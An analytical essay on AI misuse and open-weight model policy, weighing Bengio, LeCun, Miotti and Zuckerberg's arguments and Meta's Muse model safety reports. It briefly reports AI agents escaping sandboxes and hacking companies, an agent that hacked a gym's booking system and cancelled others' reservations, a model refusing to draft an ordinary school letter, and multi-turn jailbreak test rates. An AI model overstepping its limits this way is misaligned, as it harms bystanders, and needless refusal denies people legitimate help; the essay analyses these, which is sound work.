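Bengio's main objection is that whether good AI wins depends on the offense-defense balance. An attacker chooses when to strike and will choose a weapon that favours attackers. His example is a bioweapon, which someone can develop in secret and release all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. If the first strike does most of the damage, having more AIs doesn't help the defenders much.

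Bengio is writing about rogue AIs here, but most of this applies equally to people. His point about bioweapons applies less well. He thinks that humans seldom use them because the disease could come back to kill the attacker, and that an AI wouldn't have this worry. LeCun makes the same observation about humans and finds it reassuring. It is reassuring about armies and most terrorists, but not about the doomsday cult in RAND's scenario.

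Bengio says only that it is "not at all sure" the attackers would lose, while LeCun is confident that countermeasures "appear pretty quickly". They might both be right, because how quickly a countermeasure is needed depends on the attack. A bank that replaces stolen cards within a day has probably acted fast enough. Scientists developed Covid vaccines in less than a year, which was remarkably fast, but well over a million people had died by then.

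Bengio is more moderate on open release than LeCun's account of his opponents suggests. He grants that publishing models had plausibly done more good than harm up to then, because it lets academics study safety. But he asks whether company heads or elected governments should decide when this stops being true, and whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He shares LeCun's fear of concentrated power, but he would address it by giving outsiders a say in how the leading developers are run and letting trusted researchers examine the models under controls, without publishing the weights.

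### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which develops world models, and he promotes Project Tapestry, an effort by partners in many countries to train a shared open model. He no longer speaks for Meta, but he still has a stake in the argument because his company is betting against language models and limits on open release would hurt Tapestry.

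His view of misuse hardened. Around the time he was preparing to leave, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight. He responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

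In June 2026, after the United States stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", he said, as TechCentral.ie reported. His argument about defense is a good one here. Nationality doesn't separate malicious users from harmless ones, so the rule denies the models to a hospital in Lyon while a criminal in Ohio can still use them.

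At the UN's Open Source Week in New York on June 23, LeCun called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very, very widely overstated". He said that limiting access to AI for security reasons was "akin to medieval obscurantism" and compared it to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. Both quotes come from the UN's transcript, which is machine-generated and not an official record.

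LeCun had already compared AI to the printing press in 2023, but more cautiously. He told TIME that the press had helped people with bad intentions to spread misinformation, but that its benefits were so overwhelming that "you might want to live with those risks". This is a fair way to think about most technologies, and LeCun admits here that defenders won't stop everything. But unlike a book, an AI agent can carry out some of the work as well as inform its user. Limiting access also needn't resemble a ban on printing, because a hosted model that refuses to help grow a pathogen but answers almost everything else still leaves the public with nearly all the knowledge LeCun wants to spread.

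In the conversation after the speech, he said that bioweapons are hard to build, particularly for someone who doesn't want to die. He didn't claim that AI would produce a cure in time. He did argue from defense on computer security, saying that a system that can find weaknesses in other people's computers can also find them in one's own, so such systems "have their own antidotes". This is the most plausible form of symmetric defense, but it protects only those who use it, and someone has to repair each flaw before an attacker exploits it.

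He also told the United Nations audience that language models aren't very smart and therefore aren't dangerous, and that they mostly give people faster and wider access to what is already in textbooks. A poorly trained attacker lacks that kind of access. He made an exception for mathematics and coding, the skill a hacker needs most, saying that the models can invent new things "a little bit" in both fields.

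LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI's agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and the problem was leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This may be a good answer to people who fear that AI will rebel, but it is worrying for misuse, because a malicious user could deliberately ask an obedient agent for a break-in and wouldn't bother with a sandbox.

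LeCun's quarrel with Amodei became more personal in November 2026. In a reply on X to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, LeCun wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

He has a point about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Researchers at Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of its output out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). Holding back the full model seems to have achieved little. People who remember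 this have some reason to discount the next warning, but a false alarm about a model that wrote fake news is little evidence of how dangerous a model that can break into computers would be.

The accusation that Amodei wants open models banned is weaker. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and he asked instead for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chip exports (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*). Such tests could still block the publication of a model that failed them. In the testimony LeCun was replying to, Amodei had made the same point as Hassabis, that a developer can't take back a published model. LeCun's post attacks Amodei's motives, but that point is true whatever they were.

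## Meta's "Personal Superintelligence" memo (2025)

LeCun thought Meta could largely remain open as its models neared human ability. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more guarded about openness in *Personal Superintelligence*, a memo he posted on July 30, 2025. He wrote about 600 words on helping people achieve their goals but never mentioned misuse, or that some people's goals are harmful.

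### Two sentences on safety

Zuckerberg deals with danger only in the third-last paragraph of Meta's memo. He first says that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible. He then warns of "novel safety concerns" and says Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". Still, he says, a free society requires Meta to aim to "empower people as much as possible".

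Here Meta concedes that it may withhold some models. A would-be poisoner could then use those models only on Meta's servers, with Meta's safeguards in place. But Meta could keep its promise to be careful and still publish every model.

Zuckerberg doesn't say which risks he means. The word "novel" suggests dangers that the models of 2025 didn't yet pose. He opens the memo by reporting that Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves, so he may have been thinking of loss of control more than of criminals. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, counted among the risks that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But Zuckerberg uses that phrase in the next paragraph, to describe the alternative to AI as "a tool for personal empowerment". This contrast doesn't exclude malicious uses, because someone who planned a massacre with an obedient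 AI would also be using it as a tool for personal empowerment.

He also doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before Meta withheld it. The words "we choose" imply that Meta would decide, and he mentions no role for governments or outside experts.

Meta had already answered some of this in its Frontier AI Framework, a policy published in February 2025 for sorting its most advanced models by risk. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*, a high-risk model would significantly help someone towards a threat scenario without enabling them to carry it out, and a critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" it. The scenarios included the spread of deadly biological weapons and large-scale fraud, both plainly the work of malicious users. In version 1.1, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached critical risk if it couldn't reduce the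 danger.

So Zuckerberg could have named the risks and a threshold by adding one sentence. The threshold is rather permissive, though. If a rival's downloadable model would help a poisoner just as much, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable the attack. The critical category therefore gets harder to reach as other developers publish more models.

### The 2024 letter and the compute argument

A year before the memo, Zuckerberg had discussed malicious users directly in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In it he divides the harm AI might do into unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm is harm that the people running the system didn't want, such as bad health advice or, more speculatively, a model that copies itself. He thinks open models are less prone to this kind of harm because anyone can inspect and improve them. Harm is intentional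 when a bad actor uses a model to hurt people.

Zuckerberg starts on intentional harm much as LeCun did, by asking whether a model adds anything to what a search engine already offers. But he goes further than LeCun and accepts that individuals may one day use AI to create entirely new harms. He argues that "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*).

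The memo's argument is more specific than anything Andreessen or LeCun offered. Both sides have the same model, but the defender can run many more copies of it. A bank might have thousands of copies checking transactions while a fraudster can run only ten. As evidence, Zuckerberg cites Meta's social networks, where he says the company's stronger AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers who often use smaller systems.

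That is good evidence about scams on Facebook, but Meta has an advantage there besides computing power. A scammer needs an account on Meta's servers, and Meta can watch and delete that account. Nobody can watch a laboratory in a rented garage that way, and a government that doesn't know where the laboratory is can't make up for that by running more copies of a model.

Zuckerberg's argument also requires the institution with the computing power to protect the victim. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told TIME that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. He added that large actors aren't all benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to entrench themselves. A clinic in a poor country may have less computing power than the gang attacking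 it, and by Zuckerberg's reasoning the gang would then have the advantage.

The argument also doesn't depend on publishing weights. Defenders only need to be less than a generation behind, and a government can rent a hosted model. Withholding some models could make the letter's defense work better, by giving defenders the kind of head start that Anthropic later gave them with Claude Mythos Preview, so the 2025 memo may be less of a retreat from the letter than it looks.

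### Miotti's objection

Andrea Miotti, director of the AI safety group Control AI, told TIME that with catastrophic dangers "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defense has to get lucky every time. He pointed out that a virus can spread and kill in days, whereas deploying a treatment can take years.

If 100 groups independently attempt an attack and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. More computing power helps if it lowers each group's 1% chance of success, but for an attack that could kill millions, it has to lower that chance a great deal.

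Miotti's line echoes the IRA's claim that it only had to be lucky once, made after its 1984 bombing of the Grand Hotel in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher. The IRA never did kill her. Attackers can run out of people, money or time, and a complicated attack gives the defender several chances to stop it. Someone making a bioweapon has to obtain the pathogen, grow it, keep it alive and spread it, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. With five steps and an 80% chance of success at each, the plan works about a third of the time.

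But AI could help at every step. If it raised each of those chances to 95%, the plan would work about 77% of the time. Miotti's objection is therefore strong when applied to mass killing, where one success is intolerable and AI might help throughout, but weak when applied to fraud.

Miotti also objected to Zuckerberg's argument about theft. Zuckerberg had argued in the letter that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop Chinese spies stealing the weights. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg may be right about Chinese intelligence, but a lone extremist can't break into Meta and steal a model, so whether Meta publishes the weights makes a large difference for that person.

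### A safety concession or a commercial one

The memo gives safety as its only reason for caution about open release. Zuckerberg gave another reason the same day, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). A JPMorgan analyst asked him how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and sought greater returns on its infrastructure. Meta expected to invest $66 to $72 billion that year.

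Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't particularly changed, since Meta had always published some models and kept others private. He added that models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, which made him wonder whether sharing them was "really just primarily helping competitors". He also said there would be "a whole different set of safety concerns" as AI approached "real superintelligence".

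The concern about competitors came first, and Engadget noticed that this didn't fit Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he said that publishing a model didn't give away a massive advantage. Other signs also suggested a business decision. Earlier that July, leading figures in Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, a large open model, in favour of a closed one, according to CEO Insights Asia (2025). Meta had finished training Behemoth but postponed its release because the results were poor, not because it was dangerous.

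The technology writer Siegler, in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, summed up the safety paragraph as "Bye bye open source". He found it odd that safety hadn't mattered to Meta when much of the industry protested the first Llama releases. A column on Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and described the line about being careful as a safety statement that also mattered for the business.

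Zuckerberg's concern about safety predates the memo, which supports the safety reading. In 2023 Meta declined to publish Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, because people might misuse it. As Nolan recalled, Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that publishing a model might not be safe if AI's abilities changed significantly. The framework followed in February 2025.

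A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company remained committed to open source AI and also expected to train closed models, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (2025). This is consistent with Meta's history, but Meta had built its reputation for openness on publishing its leading language models, and might now stop doing so. The licence for those models, called Llama, restricted their use in critical infrastructure and with controlled substances, as SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) noted, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a murder.

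Both readings are probably right, but about different periods. On the call, Zuckerberg described the commercial problem as already happening and the safety problem as one that would come with superintelligence. By his own account, competition was the more immediate reason to withhold a model in 2025. Withholding models for competitive reasons gives the public some protection from malicious users, but only as a side effect, and that protection could disappear if Meta decided that openness was good for business again.

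### What Meta released and withheld before August 2026

On the July 2025 call, Zuckerberg reported good progress on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but Meta seems not to have released either. It kept publishing smaller research models, such as SAM 3, which picks out objects in images. When Meta released its next leading model in April 2026, its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) still referred to Llama 4 Maverick, from a year earlier, as "our previous model".

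The new model, Muse Spark, ran only on Meta's servers. People could use it through Meta's app and website, and a few selected customers could connect their own software to it. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* made the memo's "novel safety concerns" more concrete. It concluded that without safeguards the model probably posed a "high risk" of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The model was substantially better than human experts at some kinds of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards, the report rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The finished system refused 98% of requests in a test on hazardous biology and 99.4% in one on chemical agents.

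Those figures are for people who simply ask. Meta also tested the model against an AI attacker that adapted its approach over several turns. The attacker got the model to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered forbidden requests of all kinds and left out the extra filters that Meta can add because it hosts the model.

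According to the report, Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk made the key judgments about how dangerous Muse Spark was, after consulting legal and policy staff. Meta's testers assumed that users wouldn't have the weights, so they didn't check what someone could do by retraining the model to be harmful. The result supports offering Muse Spark as a hosted model but provides little evidence about whether releasing the weights would be safe. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) applies the updated framework to both open and hosted models, so an open release of a leading model would have to meet the same standards.

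Meta had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep Muse Spark hosted, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more. A model that gave Meta only one of those reasons would be a clearer test, but Meta hasn't yet faced that choice in public. Its commercial interest in hosting did grow, however. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't depend on selling access to models. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, the company opened that model to outside developers in July 2026. This put Meta in direct competition with those rivals.

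A month later, alongside *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters (individual weights). In October it published the much larger Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says this model can run on a high-end desktop computer. Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, cited security and performance, so safety was again only one of Meta's stated reasons.

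## Zuckerberg's "The Future is for Everyone" (2026)

Zuckerberg left malicious users out of his 2025 memo, but he discusses them in *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer essay that Meta published on August 10, 2026. In a passage headed "Securing Against AI Misuse in Cybersecurity, Bioterrorism, and More", he explains who would defend the public, why he expects them to win, and what companies and governments should do to help.

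Zuckerberg treats misuse, job losses, government tyranny, rivalry with China and the loss of human control over AI as cases of one problem, which is who holds power over whom. His answer to the poisoner and the hacker depends on this general theory. He told the interviewer in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people were raising.

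### Balance of power as a theory of safety

Zuckerberg favors having many superintelligent agents that work for different people and check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy or a market. A malicious user would be one more competing interest, and everyone else would keep that person in check. Zuckerberg says the conventional hope is to perfect the technology until it produces a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks this can't work, because people hold opposing values and no machine can serve all of them at once.

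Zuckerberg argues for the theory with three thought experiments, each comparing what happens when one party has superintelligence with what happens when everyone does. In the first, a superintelligent lawyer that worked for a single person could tilt trials in that person's favor, whether or not they deserved to win. If everyone had one, he says, courts would deliver justice more fairly and efficiently than they do today, when one side often has more skill and money. In the second, a lone owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but every system would be safer if everyone had one. In the third, a single company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but the economy would become more dynamic if everyone had it.

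The lawyer example is persuasive because in a trial both sides appear and argue under the same rules, and a judge decides. If their lawyers are equally good, the merits of the case should count for more. But a hacker's victim gets no notice and no turn to reply, and a judge is involved only afterwards, if the police find the hacker. The example also assumes a court strong enough to enforce its decision against either side, and somebody still has to provide that authority when the user is malicious.

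Even in court, equally good lawyers on both sides wouldn't solve everything. A vindictive man with a free and tireless lawyer could sue his former wife every week. Her lawyer could answer every claim, but the court would have no more judges to hear them, and she would still have to live with the lawsuits.

In all three examples, everyone's AI is equally good, but Zuckerberg's plan wouldn't quite achieve that. He promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. An auction is a reasonable way to share out something scarce, and he says it will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. But a landlord with ten million dollars at stake can bid more for legal help than a tenant can, and a ransomware gang that expects a large payment can outbid the clinic it is attacking. They would all have the same model, but some would have much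 more computing power to run it. That is closer to today's imbalance in litigation than to the thought experiment.

The thought experiments also leave out the options between one owner and universal access. David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls this a sleight of hand in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He says that nobody is proposing limitless AI for governments and none for individuals, and that the real alternative is "responsible, judicious regulation by accountable and elected governments". Andreessen also compared only extremes, AI everywhere and AI banned everywhere. Zuckerberg does better, since he later accepts some intermediate measures, but his thought experiments give no reason to prefer universal access to any of them.

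Wroe also doubts that the balance would be stable. He notes that during the Cold War people spent whole careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for what were largely two players, while Zuckerberg's theory has 8.3 billion. Even if the world eventually reached a balance, it might first go through a period of "carnage".

The balance is most likely to fail against people who are hard to identify and can do a lot of harm at once, so the number of players may not be the main difficulty. Hundreds of millions of people drive cars without the system collapsing, because one bad driver can do only limited damage and can usually be identified by a number plate. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side knowing who had attacked and being able to retaliate. An anonymous hacker, or a cult member who wants to die, is hard to deter this way.

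Zuckerberg offers no thought experiment about biology, but one is easy to construct. If only one person had a superintelligent biologist, that person could perhaps design a plague. If everyone had one, many more people could, and the public would be safer than today only if vaccines and treatments reliably arrived before people died. Universal access helps in the lawyer example because each lawyer cancels out the other, but biologists don't cancel out in the same way, since a cure has to be made, tested and delivered to millions of people.

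### Defenders who have more

Zuckerberg stops relying on equality when he discusses misuse. He says that people in a free society will have tools they can use for good or harm, but that the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He expects these defenders to have more computing power for AI too, so they can get much more out of the same models, and "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". His general rule is that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources".

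"Greater balance" is an odd phrase, because two sides in balance are roughly equal. In the passage on misuse, people are safe because the right people have an advantage, whereas the thought experiments rely on nobody having one.

These ideas are compatible if they apply to different relationships. Ordinary people and companies would have roughly equal access, so none could dominate the others. The police would be stronger than any criminal, and the public would control the police through elections and courts. Democracies already handle physical force more or less this way. Zuckerberg acknowledges the "constant tension" between wanting freedom and wanting a government that can keep people safe.

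Criminals don't identify themselves in advance, so a government with enough AI to overpower any hidden criminal could also overpower any law-abiding citizen, yet Zuckerberg wants a balance of power "that favors individuals". He might reply that the government would have more computing power than any gang but less than the public as a whole. That is coherent, but the public would be using its share for millions of separate purposes, while a government can direct its own share at one target. Much of the public's share would also sit in data centers belonging to Meta and a few other companies. Zuckerberg says these companies must build enough capacity for people to direct most of the world's AI towards their own goals, so individuals would depend on the companies for continued access.

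The promise of better models for defenders is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's other claims, since someone has to withhold those models from the public. He says the most dangerous scenario for balance is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. He presumably doesn't mind if a lab shares a model with the government before release, but the delay would have to be short, because he also says that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership.

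That leaves defenders with only two advantages, a lead of perhaps a few weeks in models and more computing power. Zuckerberg relied on greater computing power in his 2024 letter, and it works best where the defender can see the attacker, as Meta can on Facebook. He now extends the argument to terrorism without adding much to it. His case against malicious users therefore depends less on a balance of power than on defenders being stronger, and he never estimates how much stronger the police would need to be.

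The defenders also need an AI that does what they want. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Aguirre mostly worries about AI that nobody controls, and he wants governments to bring about a pause in advanced development. But his question also applies to misuse, because a police force can't depend on an AI that might hack the wrong target.

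Zuckerberg expects ordinary use to solve this problem. He argues that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", because people won't adopt agents they don't trust. Wide adoption shows that people trust a product, but billions of people have trusted software with serious security flaws.

### Hardening systems before release

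Zuckerberg is most specific about computer security. He first argues against restricting what individuals can do with AI, saying that giving people cybersecurity tools is how society protects "the long tail of systems". These are presumably the small websites, old programs and cheap devices that no large security team looks after. This is a good argument, because a volunteer who maintains little-known software is unlikely to be on any company's list of selected defenders but may be the only person who will ever repair it.

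He also says that widely used open source software has proven more secure because more people can find its weaknesses and fix them. He cites the use of open models to patch systems after the Hugging Face incident. He expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which presumably means that a computer could check a proof that the code lacks certain kinds of flaws. If that happened, an attacker's superintelligence would have far fewer flaws to exploit.

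Wroe thinks the comparison with open source software misses the point. Public inspection of code is good for finding accidental bugs, but security experts mainly worry about deliberate misuse, and a person who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and adapt it for an attack. Both sides could be right, because open models may well help people repair ordinary software even if openness doesn't make the models themselves safer.

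Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's "surveillance capitalist business structure", reluctantly sided with Zuckerberg on this issue. Its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, said that everyone needs capable open source AI "as much to defend ourselves as benefit ourselves". The threats he lists include attacks on voting and benefit-payment systems, and AI that manipulates, profiles or cheats people. He thinks people must be able to study AI systems to recognize and counter what they do.

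Lane's case for openness is more modest than Zuckerberg's. He wants the public to understand the attacks, but doesn't promise that everyone will be safer than today. He also suspects Meta of copying Google's Android strategy of giving software away to win the market, then adding parts that only the company controls. If everyone ran a Meta-designed AI, he said, "then we will have lost", even if it were fully open. That is awkward for a theory based on balance of power, because identical models would probably share some weaknesses, and an attacker who learned to trick one person's agent could try the same trick on everyone else's.

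Since verifiably secure code is a long way off, Zuckerberg has three proposals for the meantime. AI companies should commit "significant technical resources" to helping the government harden critical infrastructure. They should work with law enforcement to identify people who try to misuse their systems. And they should give the government intermediate training checkpoints of new models, along with technical staff.

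A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves partway through training. While the company was still finishing the model, government engineers could use the checkpoint to look for flaws in, say, the software that runs a power grid. They would gain time without delaying the release, which is why the proposal appeals to Zuckerberg.

It is hard to say how much time they would gain. A half-trained model is usually weaker than the finished one, so it might miss flaws that the finished model would find on the day of its release. Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair and install it without shutting down the grid. An American agency would probably give little attention to a hospital in Kenya or a small firm's booking system. Developers tend to add most of their safeguards late in training, so an early checkpoint would be especially useful to a thief.

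The plan wouldn't require the company to wait if the repairs weren't ready in time. Zuckerberg prefers "close proactive collaboration" to a fixed process and timeline for reviews. His plan still improves on Andreessen, who asked governments to strengthen society's defenses but gave them no early access to the models they would be defending against.

The proposal also gives the government a model before citizens have it. Zuckerberg says this would not cause an imbalance of power, and he is probably right when the government uses the model to repair the power grid. But a model that finds flaws in American systems can also find them in a journalist's phone, and he suggests no rule about what the government may do with its early copy.

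### Biology and waiting for examples

Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He recognizes that the abilities scientists need to design drugs could also help bad actors design harmful compounds. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely this is. Amodei, by contrast, thinks biology favours attackers.

Zuckerberg notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but that this has "rarely become a significant issue". He suggests that there may be less money in it than in cyberattacks. If he is right that lack of motive has been the main obstacle, better AI might change little, because it doesn't make people more murderous. But if some people have wanted to do it and lacked the skill, as Aum Shinrikyo largely did with its biological weapons, AI could remove that obstacle, and we could infer little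 about the next decade from the good record of past ones.

A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose nobody has released an engineered pandemic in 40 years. If the chance were a constant 7% each year, a 40-year stretch without one would still happen about one time in twenty. So the record alone can't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming, even before accounting for AI's effects.

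Zuckerberg's main proposal is to limit the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge. This has a big advantage over model safeguards because it applies whether an attacker used Meta's AI, a Chinese one or a textbook. It also has weaknesses, since many ingredients have innocent uses and a pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample. Zuckerberg leaves the details to the government and doesn't mention the companies that make DNA to order, which are an obvious place to start.

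He also wants faster development of cures and vaccines, and quicker approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. This would be worth doing even if there were never an attack. In an attack, it would help only after people had started falling ill, and he doesn't say how fast development and approval would need to be.

Zuckerberg says that if "harmful examples" begin to emerge, "then we should adjust our strategy" to mitigate the risk. This is sensible for many kinds of misuse. Banks learn about a new fraud from its first victims, change their systems and reimburse people. The approach works because the first case is small and the systems can still be changed afterwards.

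Neither condition is certain to hold here. The first example might be an epidemic. And if the attacker used a model whose weights Meta had already published, Meta couldn't take it back, though it could change its plans for later models. This is Casey Newton's central criticism of how Zuckerberg handles catastrophic misuse. Newton, who writes Platformer, says Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack.

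Newton is a little unfair, since controls on dangerous materials and early repairs to infrastructure are meant to prevent such harms. But Zuckerberg doesn't make the release of a dangerous model depend on those measures being in place. He asks the government to control materials and expects Meta to keep releasing models in the meantime.

The policy's safety depends heavily on what Zuckerberg counts as an example. It would be much safer if he changed course after a failed plot, or after a laboratory test in which novices grew a virus with AI's help, than if he waited for deaths. Meta already responds to warnings of this kind. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, Meta could not rule out in October 2026 that its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, would reach the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without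 safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Meta added them without waiting for deaths, so its practice on hosted models is more cautious than the essay.

Wroe says that Zuckerberg "exempted biological threats" from the balance of power, and argues that if the most dangerous use needs an exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for the others. The exemption is only partial, because Zuckerberg ends the passage by saying that the long-term answer to such risks is to speed up science. A strategy can also work against some dangers and not others. But Wroe's argument does count against Zuckerberg's broader claim that balance of power is the foundation of safety, since Zuckerberg relies mostly on customs officers, drug regulators and Meta's own safeguards to deal with biological threats.

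### The limits Zuckerberg accepts

The essay contains more limits than its slogans might suggest. Most are brief, and several leave open who would apply them.

| What Zuckerberg accepts | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| "Important legal and safety boundaries" on what agents do | Lawmakers for the legal ones, unstated for the others |
| Restrictions on individuals' access "when truly required" | Unstated |
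| "Potentially some period of advantage" for the government in using advanced systems | AI companies and the government, case by case |
| More time to reduce new risks when America's lead is more than a few months | AI companies and the government, case by case |
| A new strategy on biology if harmful examples emerge | Unstated |
| Safety criteria for releasing Meta's models | Meta's independent directors |
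| A joint response if a self-improving AI behaves harmfully | AI companies |

For an ordinary malicious user, the safety boundaries matter most because they would determine which requests an agent refuses. Zuckerberg illustrates alignment with a case of excessive refusal. He says a rival's model wouldn't help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He gives no example of a request that Meta's agent should refuse, so it is unclear where he would set its boundaries.

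A recent case suggests why the boundaries have to cover more than crime. According to 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*, an Australian man asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations. The man wasn't malicious, since he had only asked for a place in a class, but the agent pursued his goal at other people's expense. 404 Media also complains that Zuckerberg never considers that people might not use their agents for good. That is a fair description of his opening pages, where agents plan recipes and monitor people's sleep, but it is wrong about the essay as a whole.

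Two of the concessions are about timing. The government may use an advanced system before the public does, and companies may take longer to address new risks when America is well ahead. Newton reads Zuckerberg as treating any precaution that slows American releases by a month as a safety hazard in itself. Zuckerberg comes close to saying that, but he also writes that in some cases "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions". Making that extra time depend on America's lead is strange from a potential victim's point of view, because whether a model could help someone poison a city doesn't depend on how far behind the Chinese labs are. However, a delay would achieve less if an equally dangerous Chinese model came out anyway.

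Zuckerberg's most concrete concession is that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He writes that it isn't in the world's interests, or his own, for him alone to decide how superintelligence is deployed. For Muse Spark in April, two Meta executives had made the key safety judgments.

The directors will have some independence from those executives, but less from Zuckerberg. He describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company", and a founder with most of the votes can replace directors he disagrees with. He also wrote that the board would review each release, but it isn't clear that the board could stop one. He encourages other companies to adopt similar structures and suggests an industry-wide version, which would be harder for any single founder to control.

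Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI have since signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding. Because Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, an outside auditor would be a useful additional check, provided the auditor is allowed to publish unwelcome results.

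### A mode that Meta cannot read

Zuckerberg wants companies to help the police identify people who misuse AI. He also promises a fully private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider "can see or grant access to your information". If Meta can't grant access, it can't give the police conversations from that mode, even if they have a warrant.

He compares this mode to Meta's WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. WhatsApp's servers only pass messages along, but an AI agent has to read its instructions to carry them out, so encryption between two phones isn't enough if the agent runs in a data center. One solution is a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs on a company's server. The server's hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that even the company can't read it.

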